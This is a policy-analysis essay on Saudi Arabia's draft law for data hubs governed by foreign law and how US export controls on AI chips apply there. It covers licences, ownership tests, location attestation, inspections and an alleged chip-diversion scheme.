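Cloud providers often run several customers' work on one chip, in turns or at the same time. Nvidia's software can divide an H100 or a B200 into as many as seven isolated parts, each with its own share of the memory. Suppose the Japanese retailer rents one part of a B200 in a virtual hub and the Brazilian bank rents another. Japanese law governs the retailer's content, Brazilian law governs the bank's content, and Saudi law governs the chip.

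The draft requires a hub to be physically isolated from the rest of the data centre. The published summaries mention no such requirement between customers within a hub, so they seem to be allowed to share a chip. Singh warns that hosting data from several jurisdictions could be hard to manage, but doesn't describe a rule for resolving conflicts.

The provider could usually comply with both customers' home laws. If a Japanese court ordered it to keep the retailer's files and a Brazilian court ordered it to delete the bank's, it could do both. Problems arise when the customers share something. If the retailer and the bank took turns using the same memory, an order to preserve the data the retailer had left there would keep the bank from using that memory. If they trained a model together, one set of weights would belong to two customers with different home laws. The provider could avoid this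 by letting only one of them sign the contract, but a court in the other's country might not accept the result.

An extended hub avoids that problem because the guest country's law covers both subscribers. The bank's home courts might still make demands of the bank, but only one foreign law would apply to the hub.

When customers under different laws share a chip in a virtual hub, an export checker can't record a single "governing law" for it. Timing measurements would place the B200 near Riyadh and attestation would identify it, but both results would be the same for the retailer's half of the work and the bank's. The record would have to list the governing law by customer and date, which tests of the chip could not supply.

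### Importing, reselling and re-exporting the equipment

None of the published accounts mentions a rule on importing, reselling or re-exporting equipment. That includes Al Tamimi's summary of articles 3 to 10, which deal with setting up and running hubs, the powers of the authority in charge, and ending the arrangements. As O'Connell describes it, the register of hubs would list hubs, foreign states and agreements, but not chips.

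The gap may not matter much in a virtual hub, since ordinary Saudi customs and commercial law would apply to the provider's equipment. A private hub is a harder case. If Greece wanted to send its rack on to Dubai, Saudi customs officers would normally control the exit, but the rack might be part of the protected technology stack. The bilateral agreement could require Greece to declare such shipments. Without such a clause, the two governments might disagree about whether Saudi officials could open the crate.

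The summaries also don't cover which state's rules would govern what happens to the AI chips when an arrangement ends. The draft provides a transition period, which Pinsent Masons says is meant for moving data and services to other hosts. A tax database can move to Athens over a cable, but thousands of chips would stay in the data hall until somebody bought them, shipped them or put them to another use.

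In May 2025, some political analysts and people in the industry expected the draft law to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that the United States then restricted, according to Computer Weekly. The law might help politically, if American officials trusted a hub under a friendly state's law more than an ordinary Saudi data centre. But it can't legally lift the restrictions by itself, because Saudi Arabia has no power to waive an American licence requirement, even if it agrees not to apply its own law in a data centre near Riyadh.

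## What a verified Saudi location proves about export compliance

A rack in a Saudi hub has to comply with US export rules whatever law governs the hall, and a successful location check can make compliance look easy to establish. Suppose a chip near Riyadh signs a new challenge and the reply reaches a Riyadh landmark within 2 ms. An export official might then reason:

- The reply came from the licensed chip.
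- The chip is in Saudi Arabia.
- The licence covers Saudi Arabia.
- So the export complies with US rules.

The first three statements can all be true while the last is false.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Attestation shows that a genuine chip responded, but not that the chip arrived under a particular licence. Suppose BIS licensed 1,000 B200s for the company in Riyadh and the hall contains 1,200, because someone brought in 200 more from a neighbouring country. All 1,200 would respond on time with valid signatures. To identify the unlicensed chips, the official needs shipping records that tie each serial number to the licence.

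The claim that the chip is in Saudi Arabia is the best supported of the three. For a hall close to a landmark, a 2 ms reply is strong evidence if the key has stayed in the chip and the landmark is trustworthy.

"The licence covers Saudi Arabia" is true in the sense that BIS approved a shipment there. But a verified Saudi location would prove compliance only if BIS had approved any use of the chip by anybody in the country. Section 750.7 of the export regulations limits a licence to the items, end uses and parties described in the application, and BIS can add conditions. Similarly, a student on a visa who is in the right country may still have dropped out of the course or taken a job that the visa prohibits.

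To reach the conclusion, the official would also have to establish that:

- the company named in the licence still has the chip;
- neither that company nor its ultimate parent is based in a country that the licence excludes;
- the company, and anyone who uses the chip over the internet, is using it for a permitted purpose;
- the company has met the licence's other conditions.

A verified location outside Saudi Arabia is much stronger evidence of a violation than a verified Saudi location is of compliance, because a chip licensed only for Riyadh has no permission to be in Shanghai. Being in Saudi Arabia is necessary for compliance with such a licence, but not sufficient.

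*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule that took effect in July, allows advanced chips to go to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are UAE government agencies or approved companies. Two identical racks could stand side by side in Abu Dhabi, one belonging to an approved company and the other to a company that BIS hasn't approved. Only the second would need a licence, but both would give the same replies to a landmark.

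The approval for UAE government agencies doesn't extend to government-owned corporations or contractors. Two Emirati AI companies have approval for now, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep it. The legal status of their chips could therefore change even if the chips stay in the same place.

### The country and the parent company

The Riyadh rack needed a licence even before the November 2026 rule, because Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4. A January 2025 rule extended the licence requirement worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the extension. It kept enforcing the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the Federal Register notice explains, so a rack shipped to Riyadh in March 2026 needed a licence.

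A separate test depends on who receives the chips. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), exports of advanced chips to a company need a licence if the company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies even if the company receiving the chips is located elsewhere.

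Suppose a company registered in Riyadh belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. The Riyadh company's ultimate parent is in China, so the company fails the test even if all its staff and chips are in Saudi Arabia.

BIS introduced this test in November 2023. It issued the May 2026 guidance because companies had asked whether the test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing parts of the 2025 rule. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that the guidance also covers computers and other products that contain the chips. In November, the preamble to the new remote-access rule still described the headquarters requirement as an existing control.

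The table shows how the country and the recipient combine, assuming that no licence exception or special end-use restriction applies and that the November rule left the July terms for the UAE in place.

| Who receives the chips | Riyadh | Abu Dhabi | Kuala Lumpur | Athens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Licence | No licence if BIS has approved the company | No licence if the exporter meets reporting rules | No licence |
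| Greek government agency | Licence | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Saudi company with no foreign parent | Licence | Licence, unless BIS has approved the company | Licence | No licence |
| Company with a Chinese ultimate parent | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

An official can use a location check to determine which country a chip is in, but not which company received it. The recipient matters even in Riyadh, where every company in the table needs a licence, because a licence for the Saudi company wouldn't permit the company with a Chinese parent to receive the chips.

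### End uses and remote customers

Part 744 of the regulations restricts certain uses and users, even when a shipment would otherwise need no licence. Because Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, one of these restrictions applies to goods for missile systems, including drones, with a range of at least 300 km. The restriction covers design work as well as the finished missile, so simulating a missile's flight on a chip near Riyadh could violate it.

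Cloud computing has been harder to fit into the rules because the customer never receives the chip. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it would have needed a licence to buy.

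The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats supplying large amounts of computing to certain companies as a controlled end use of the chips, but it does not make every cloud rental an export. The companies are again those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. A chip supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability, that the chips are for a data centre that will directly or indirectly provide these companies with this computing.

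The controlled use can also begin after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company on this scale, the owner, operator or other party making the change must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a party that took no part in the original sale.

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so just over 750 of them reach it. A B200 scores about 36,000, so a rack of 72 scores about 2.6 million, and a Chinese company would have to rent five such racks to cross the threshold. The count can include several sites if the operator has linked them to share resources and balance work as one system. The May guidance on companies that receive the chips themselves mentions no such minimum.

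Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt. Two customers with the same ownership could therefore rent equal numbers of chips, and the provider might need a licence for only one of them. BIS would have to know what each customer was running to tell which one.

Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or risk future export restrictions. The rule also makes assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable. A Saudi data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could therefore face a dispute over what the law was at the time, even if everyone agrees where the chips were.

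### What the United States has authorised for Humain

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, is the main publicly known Saudi buyer. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy advanced US chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the decision on 19 November 2025.

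Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but it didn't say what the requirements were. In January, the Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation, suggested publicising them as part of a clearer roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf. Commerce does not appear to have done so.

An outsider therefore can't check whether a Humain chip complies with the full terms of its authorisation. The conditions might restrict particular customers, require BIS's consent before Humain moves a server, or limit who can enter the data hall. Humain could break several such conditions and the chip could still pass a location check.

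Attestation could help check compliance with the published limit of 35,000 chips. If 36,000 different GB300s responded from Humain's halls, Humain would have more than this authorisation allowed, and BIS could check whether it had approved the rest separately. A count below 35,000 would prove less, because chips that are switched off or disconnected don't respond.

Humain has since announced more capacity. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), the October plan includes 50 MW for an unnamed US customer. A Blackwell chip uses very roughly 2 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, so the plan's 84 MW might power about 40,000 of them, more than the whole 2025 approval. However, Humain may use different chips, and Commerce may have approved more since.

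About 60% of the new capacity would serve a company other than Humain. That company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check who its ultimate parent is or whether it will pass some of the computing on to others. BIS might have this information through its reporting requirements, but a landmark in Riyadh couldn't provide it.

### Whether foreign law changes the destination

If Greek law governed a data hall near Riyadh, would US export rules treat a chip there as being in Greece? The answer matters because the Greek government can receive the chip without a licence in Athens but needs one in Riyadh.

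Applying foreign law in the hub would almost certainly not change the export destination, because BIS's country groups list countries and the hub would still be on Saudi territory. A shipment of chips from Taiwan to the hub would be a reexport to Saudi Arabia. If the licensed company in the next hall handed chips over to the Greek government, that would be an in-country transfer. However, the arrangement that brings in foreign law may well change who the end user is.

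US rules on embassies support this reading. Section 740.11 of the export regulations lets certain government recipients receive some goods without an individual licence. Part of this exception covers the diplomatic and consular missions that "cooperating governments", which include most NATO members, have in Saudi Arabia and many other countries. If US export law treated the Greek embassy in Riyadh as part of Greece, it wouldn't need a separate provision for Greek missions abroad.

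A Greek hub probably couldn't use that exception anyway, because it wouldn't be a diplomatic or consular mission. In October 2023, BIS also restricted the exception for advanced chips going to D:4 countries, keeping only the part for the US government. BIS may have changed the details since, but its May 2026 guidance still refers to the section that contains this restriction.

The US State Department's rules on arms exports work differently, though they don't cover ordinary commercial AI chips. Under section 120.50 of those rules, giving a defence article to a foreign embassy in the United States is an export. A Washington dealer who delivered a controlled night-vision device to the Greek embassy across the city would have exported it without taking it out of the country.

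Even the arms rule describes the embassy as being in the United States, and it counts the change of recipient as an export. BIS has a similar provision for certain encryption software in section 734.17, but not for chips. It could write one for zones under foreign law.

A chip's destination would still be Saudi Arabia even if it were in a hub under Chinese law. But a Chinese company that received the chip would fail the headquarters test, and a Chinese government agency based in Beijing would probably also count as headquartered in China. BIS could also act against Saudi Arabia itself. In the November rule, Commerce threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a less favourable export status.

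The next four cases use the same verified location. In each, a B200 in a hall near Riyadh replies to the local landmark within 2 ms, and both the chip's signature and the landmark are trustworthy.

### A US company operating under US law

Suppose an American cloud company runs the hall as an extended hub, and the US and Saudi Arabia have agreed that US law will govern the hall. The reply shows that the chip is in Saudi Arabia, so the company needed authorisation to bring it there.

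The company's nationality doesn't remove the need for a licence either. The November rule's exclusion for US-headquartered buyers applies in the five countries the rule added, and BIS states no such exclusion for Saudi Arabia. The official would therefore need to see the licence and confirm that it names this company and permits this use.

The customers are harder to check. An American operator would need a further licence if it began supplying enough computing to a company with a Chinese parent. The operator's customer contracts and usage records would be the main evidence.

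That evidence should at least be easier to obtain here than in the other cases, because BIS can demand records from the company's US headquarters and a US court can punish a refusal. But this depends mostly on the operator being American. The same company would be about as exposed to US courts if it operated in an ordinary Saudi data centre.

Humain's plan for an unnamed American customer may reverse these roles. If Humain runs the chips and the customer rents them, the operator is Saudi and the remote user is American. The official would have to check Humain against its authorisation, and then find out whether the American company was reselling capacity to anyone the remote-access rule covers.

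### An allied government's private hub

Even if the Greek government runs the hall itself, keeps copies of its tax records there and fully controls the servers, the location check shows that the chip's destination is Saudi Arabia. Greece's good standing with the United States might help it get a licence, but it doesn't replace one.

The official needs to know how Greece obtained the chip. If it came directly from a supplier, the licence should name the Greek government as the end user. If the licensed Saudi company next door handed it over, the official should look for an authorisation of that transfer.

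The headquarters test is simple to apply to a Greek ministry, which has no parent company. But if Greece hired a private firm to run the hub and gave it control of the servers, that firm might also be an end user. BIS refused to extend its approval of UAE government agencies to their contractors, which suggests it would want to know about a contractor at the hub.

BIS could also find it hard to confirm that the chips are being used as the licence permits. Greece might tell BIS that the chips process tax records and then let its defence ministry use them. The licence might allow this, but the official would need its terms and Greece's account of the work to find out. In a private hub, Greece might refuse to show its usage logs or claim immunity for them. A good relationship between the governments would make the official more willing to accept Greece's word, but the location check would provide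 no evidence that Greece's account was true.

### An operator with a Chinese parent

Suppose instead that a German cloud company runs the Saudi hall as an extended hub under German law, and the company belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. An official who recorded only the chip's location, the operator's nationality and the governing law might find nothing to worry about.

Under the headquarters test, the German company counts as having a Chinese ultimate parent, so sending it the chip required a licence that covered it. BIS might have granted one, so the company's ownership alone doesn't prove a violation. But if the supplier held only a licence to sell to an unrelated Saudi company, the German company should not have received the chip.

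A verified Saudi location doesn't establish ownership. Avellar and Grunewald recommend enhanced know-your-customer checks, in which exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and say it works for screening before export but not for monitoring afterwards.

This limitation would matter if a Chinese group bought the German company a year after delivery. The operator's name, its staff and the chips' location could all stay the same. The headquarters test would require a licence for any further delivery. It's less clear whether the takeover alone would count as a change of end user for the chips already delivered, since the same company would still be running them. A condition in the original licence might settle the question.

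Even if an official discovers that a company has a Chinese parent, the company may not have to switch off its chips. The May 2026 guidance does not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations to stop using or servicing the chips they already have, until BIS tells them otherwise. They could still need a licence for new chips, or for later providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

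### A virtual hub with customers from several states

A Saudi company runs the hall as a virtual hub and rents out H100s alongside the B200. Its customers are a Japanese retailer, a Brazilian bank and an Irish software company that belongs to a Chinese group, and each rents 800 H100s. Every chip is near Riyadh, and the location check returns the same result for all of them.

The retailer and the bank have no Chinese parent, so their rentals don't count towards the remote-access threshold unless they pass computing on to a company that has one. The Irish company's 800 chips have a total processing performance of nearly 12.7 million, above the threshold of 12 million. The Saudi provider therefore needs a licence to supply the Irish company, unless the recommender exemption applies. It would still need one if the rental were split between linked data centres in Riyadh and Jeddah.

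The draft Saudi law and the US rule would classify this customer differently. Under the Saudi draft, Irish law would govern the company's content because it is incorporated in Ireland, assuming Saudi Arabia had approved Ireland. The US rule would group it with companies from China because its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The US official could therefore have an accurate list of which law governs each customer's content and still miss the customer they are looking for.

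To decide the case, the official would need to know who owns each customer, how much computing each receives, whether any resell it, and what programs the Irish company runs. Contracts and allocation records could provide most of this information. They are the provider's own business records and probably not customer content under the Saudi draft, so Saudi law would ordinarily determine whether the provider could disclose them. Information about the programs would be more sensitive and might fall under Irish law.

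A January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China already requires applicants to list remote end users that are located in, or whose ultimate parents are based in, China or seven other places (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule doesn't govern this Saudi hub, but a similar list would help an official far more than another timing measurement.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to its customers, and comparing a customer's declared use with its usual line of business. They rate the effectiveness of timing-based location checks as high, the audits as medium, and the comparisons as low. These ratings measure how well each method does its own job. The Saudi provider could pass a timing-based location check every hour and still be supplying the Irish company illegally.

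### What the location does establish

Under the stated assumptions, a 2 ms reply proves that this chip was not in China or any other foreign country when it replied. If someone alleged that the chip was in Shanghai at the time, the official could reject the allegation without knowing who owns the company.

Verifying that a chip is in Saudi Arabia is useful because possession gives a Chinese company more than remote access does. A company with the chip in its own Shanghai data centre could keep using it after the United States objected. If the company instead rented a chip in Riyadh, the operator could end its access by disconnecting the account, although the chip might already have done a great deal of prohibited work by then.

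To see how much the location check should change an official's mind, suppose that out of every 100 chips licensed for Riyadh, 5 are now in China, 10 are still in Riyadh but used by customers that the rules prohibit, and 85 are compliant. Before any check, a randomly chosen chip has a 15% chance of being in violation.

If every chip in Riyadh gives a fast reply and none of those in China can, 95 chips pass. Ten of them serve prohibited customers, so the chance that a chip that passed is in violation is 10/95, or about 10.5%. The check excludes the smuggled chips but doesn't detect any of the prohibited customers. If stricter location checks led some buyers to rent chips in Riyadh instead of smuggling them to China, more of the chips that passed would be in violation.

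## Who can physically reach the chips: host, guest and inspector

A location check can't detect when a licensed chip that stays near Riyadh serves a prohibited customer. An official who suspected this would want to send someone to inspect the hardware, question the staff and read the logs. Whether that visit could happen depends on who holds the chips, who is responsible for them and who may enter the room.

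### Possession, custody and right of entry

Suppose Greece runs a private hub, reserved for its own government, in part of a data centre near Riyadh. The Greek technicians have possession of the chips, because they can switch them off, open them or carry them out. The Greek government has legal custody, meaning it is responsible for keeping them. A Saudi firefighter has neither, but may have a right of entry if the hall catches fire. The chips' owner could be another party, such as a leasing company whose staff have never been inside.

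The published summaries of the Saudi draft law don't specify who would hold the chips, so the table's answer is an inference from who operates each kind of hub and which immunities apply.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The guest country's staff | The operator's staff | The Saudi provider's staff |
| Legal custody | The guest country | The operator, whose compliance the guest country must ensure | The Saudi provider |
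| Saudi officials' right of entry | Emergencies, or as the bilateral agreement allows | As in a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | Ordinary Saudi law |

The immunities are strongest in a private hub. O'Connell describes its premises, data and staff as protected from local intervention except in emergencies. O'Connell's examples are fire and national emergency, and Singh adds floods and cybersecurity threats. A cybersecurity threat is harder to confirm than a visible fire, because the only evidence might be the word of the official who wants to enter.

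That exception makes a private hub more like a consulate than an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no exception for fires, so firefighters need the ambassador's consent to enter an embassy. The 1963 convention on consulates lets the host assume consent in a fire or similar disaster. The Saudi draft goes further. According to Pinsent Masons, nothing in it may prejudice the Kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Saudi officials could cite that clause to justify an entry that Greece considered unlawful.

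Saudi Arabia would also protect and supply the hall. Al Tamimi says the Kingdom would provide protection and "necessary resources" to private hubs, and O'Connell expects the bilateral agreements to include a promise to safeguard connectivity. Saudi Arabia would therefore control the police outside, the electricity grid and the international cables. A hall of 10,000 Blackwell chips needs about 20 MW, and its backup generators would run out of fuel within days if no one refilled them. Saudi Arabia could stop the chips by cutting off power and fuel, without anyone entering the hall. The chips would then stop answering landmark servers, and a verifier couldn't tell whether they had lost power or been smuggled out.

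### The day after the wind-down ends

The Saudi Council of Ministers, or a body it delegates, could end any hub arrangement on two grounds. The main one, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, is protecting "the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty". The other is the loss of diplomatic relations with the foreign state.

The law's protections would then continue for a while, but the summaries differ on how long. Pinsent Masons gives 120 days from termination for every type of hub, or longer if the termination notice allows it. Al Tamimi gives 120 days only for virtual hubs, and says the bilateral agreement would set the period for private and extended ones. Reed Smith gives an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub, which is closer to Al Tamimi's account. A guest country that wanted certainty would specify a period in the agreement.

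If Saudi Arabia ended the Greek arrangement on 1 January 2027 and the 120 days applied, they would run out on 1 May. Greece would presumably still own its chips after that, since none of the summaries mentions a transfer of ownership, and it would still possess them if its technicians were in the hall. But the hall and the technicians would have lost the hub law's protection. Saudi officials could enter under ordinary Saudi law, and the technicians would have to leave if their visas had ended. Whoever controlled the doors, probably the landlord or the police, would then possess the chips.

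Greece could still invoke the general immunity of states, which usually protects government property in non-commercial use from seizure by foreign courts. That legal argument wouldn't put anyone acting for Greece in the building. A German cloud company with an extended hub wouldn't normally have even that argument. In a virtual hub, little might change between 1 May and 2 May, because a Saudi company would own and hold the chips on both days and only the law for customers' content would change.

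Article 45 of the Vienna Convention requires the host to respect and protect an embassy's premises and property even after relations end. Under the draft, by contrast, a break in relations is one of the reasons for ending a hub's protection, so Greece would lose its immunities when it had the most reason to want them.

US export rules would still apply. If a Saudi agency took over the chips and used them, that would be an in-country transfer, which can require a BIS licence. Greece could ship the chips to Athens without a licence, but it would have to dismantle and pack thousands of servers and clear them through Saudi customs within 120 days. A sale to a Saudi buyer would need BIS's approval, which might not come in time. The original licence could deal with this by naming a custodian to take the chips if the hub closed.

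### How a BIS check abroad works

BIS sends people to visit foreign buyers for end-use checks. These checks test whether the buyer and the stated use are legitimate and whether the buyer is complying with the licence, according to *Export Controls*, a guide from the International Trade Administration, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification after the goods have arrived.

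The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the most detailed official account of the procedure:

1. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky transactions, and proposes which to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the foreign government.
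3. The officer visits the place where the goods should be, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. The specialist records the result within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. If the rating is bad, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list and starts further action.

BIS rates a check "favorable" if the buyer is using the goods as the licence allows and "unfavorable" if the officer found signs of a violation. A check is "unverified" if the officer couldn't finish it, for instance because the company didn't cooperate or restricted access to the building. The auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94, or about one in seven, unverified. The unverified share could be quite different for AI chips in the Gulf.

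The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officers posted abroad, including one in Dubai but none in Saudi Arabia. An officer would probably have to fly in to see the Riyadh rack. BIS can also send agents from the United States.

US law authorises these officers to make checks, but not to force entry in Riyadh. They need the agreement of the company that controls the hall. Saudi Arabia also has to consent, or at least not object, because the officers are doing official work on its territory. Friendly governments often allow such visits without a formal decision each time, which may be why the audit describes notifying governments "and/or companies".

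BIS's main response to a refusal is commercial. The International Trade Administration warns that if BIS can't carry out a check, the company may face closer scrutiny of its licences or go onto the Unverified List or the stricter Entity List, even if it was willing to be checked. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days. This is a serious threat to a Saudi company that needs a licence for every rack, as long as BIS carries it out. The auditors found that specialists hadn't always completed the required action after unverified checks.

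### When the premises need a second consent

In an ordinary Saudi data centre, the inspector needs permission from the company and the Saudi government. In the Greek private hub, the inspector needs Greece's permission instead of the company's, and legal immunity protects Greece if it refuses. Saudi Arabia could approve the visit and issue the visas but still have no right to let the inspector in, because an export check isn't an emergency. Each government could also blame the other for the delay.

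To inspect an extended hub, an inspector might need consent from Saudi Arabia, the German company that runs the hall and the German government. Whether the German government's consent is needed depends on whether the premises are inviolable, and CMS finds the draft unclear on that. A virtual hub has no such privileges, so the inspector would need consent only from the provider and Saudi Arabia. The customer's home state might still object if the inspector wanted to see the customer's files.

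BIS's usual penalty, adding a party to the Unverified List, also works less well against a government. Listing a trading company in Dubai is routine, but listing the finance ministry of a NATO ally would cause a diplomatic incident. BIS would probably settle for processing licences more slowly or accepting Greece's assurances.

The time to secure access is therefore before the chips arrive. There are three documents in which to do it.

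Saudi Arabia and Greece could specify in their bilateral agreement that the hub's immunities don't prevent export checks. But the United States wouldn't be a party, so they could amend the clause or choose not to enforce it, unless they had clearly given the United States a right of its own. Separate agreements with the United States would bind Greece to its consent as guest and Saudi Arabia to its consent as host.

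The export licence would probably be quicker. BIS could require, as a condition of the licence, that Greece waive the immunity of the premises for a visit at, say, 48 hours' notice, and that Saudi Arabia admit the inspector. Companies that apply for BIS's validated end-user status already make a similar promise, agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. Commerce's unpublished conditions for Humain may include something similar. A licence condition can't force Greece to let the inspector in, but a refusal would itself be a violation, which could justify BIS in stopping further deliveries.

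Greece's contract with its supplier could give the supplier a right to inspect and to withhold spare parts and support if Greece refused. That would be useful if Greece were more willing to admit a company's engineers than a foreign government's agents.

The terms should also limit what an inspector sees. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment during certain inspections while the inspectors examine the rest. An export inspector could similarly check the chips' identities without seeing the screens, the customer files or the rest of the network. Greece could more easily agree in advance to that kind of visit than to an open-ended search. But the visit would be less helpful for finding a prohibited use, because most of the evidence for that is in the logs.

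### What an inspection has to test

Access to a site is of little use if the inspector then counts the wrong things. The best example is the indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, which US prosecutors unsealed on 19 March 2026. The charges are allegations, and Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the men deceived it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a front company in Southeast Asia pretended to be the end user of the servers it bought in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, where at least $510 million worth allegedly went between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

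The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working dummy servers during the scheme, and filled a rented warehouse with them when Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they later used some of the same dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department post-shipment inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes.

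The indictment alleges other steps that would matter more for a hub than the hair dryer, which has had most of the attention. It describes false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases, an effort to control where auditors could go, and a "friendly" auditor. Better tools for examining stickers would not protect an inspector against any of these.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that the company should name its representatives in advance so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival. They also recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering and physically test whether equipment works. Because people can forge serial numbers, they suggest using the numbers as a first screen and confirming the result by attestation of a chip that is switched on, since a dummy can't produce a valid signature.

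The electricity meter is another good check. A hall's power use should match the number of chips the company says it is running, and neither a dummy nor a false lease uses electricity. This wouldn't work in a warehouse, where even genuine servers are boxed and switched off. An inspector there could choose several boxes at random and watch the company install and start the servers.

The inspector has to choose which servers to check, because a company that picks them itself needs only a few genuine ones to pass. In a private hub, the same risk arises if Greece decides which racks are too sensitive to show.

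To choose well, the inspector also needs a reliable list of what should be there. Even if everything in a declared hall matches the list, inspecting it won't reveal whether there is an undeclared hall elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme.

BIS would also have to examine the evidence its officers brought back. The inspector general's auditors found that supervisors had sometimes approved ratings without having received the evidence from the inspections. If nobody else looks at an officer's photographs, only the officer can notice that they show a row of dummies.

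### Asking for the chip instead of visiting it

A mail-in inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald call a random return request, does not require entering the hall. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry of chips and owners, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver the selected chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

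The number of requests can be fairly small. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* at random, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests have about a 95% chance of including a missing one, but if 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%. This method works for detecting a large theft but is much less reliable for detecting the loss of a few dozen chips out of many thousands.

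Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examined the original. Inspecting newer systems may be more disruptive. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks have four chips in each server tray, and an operator would probably have to send the whole tray, which would interrupt more of the customers' work.

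Shanghai is about eight hours from Riyadh by air, so a smuggler could in principle take a chip out of a server in China and get it to the embassy within 48 hours, or even 24. Requiring a well-known courier to collect the chip, as the proposal suggests, would make that harder, as would a shorter deadline for buyers in the same city as the embassy. Doing this repeatedly, and clearing customs each time, would be far more burdensome for a smuggler than answering a request honestly. But a return request can't rule out China as firmly as a 2 ms reply from a chip whose key is secure.

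Embassy staff face the same forgeries as inspectors. A smuggler could put the requested serial number on a different chip or send a replica. To detect this, the embassy would need a working server to start the chip and check its signature, as well as secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, and they name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia but not Riyadh.

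In one respect, this would suit an immune hub like the Greek one better than an inspection would, because no foreign official has to enter. Greek technicians could remove the chip themselves, and its working memory would be erased when they cut the power.

Greece would still have to agree, and it might have good reasons to refuse. The chip would leave a protected hall, cross Riyadh under Saudi law and enter another government's embassy, where neither Greek nor Saudi officials could follow it without permission. A security agency wouldn't readily put that chip back into a server that handled tax records. Greece could instead ask to have the chip tested at a bench just outside the hub, with Greek, Saudi and American staff present. This would preserve most of the value of the request, remove the journey and make a deadline of an hour or two possible.

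If Greece refused, BIS would know that Greece hadn't delivered the chip. As with a refused inspection, it wouldn't know where the chip was.

### Long access and the chip's key

Attestation is reliable only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key. People who have the chip for months, with their own tools and no one watching, are best placed to copy the key. In a private hub, these are the guest country's technicians, though after a termination they could be the host's.

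Security researchers reported in 2025 that people with physical access to servers had recovered attestation keys from some widely used server CPUs. The result doesn't show that anyone can do the same to an Nvidia chip, but it is a good reason not to assume a factory key is permanently safe when a government with a large budget holds the chip.

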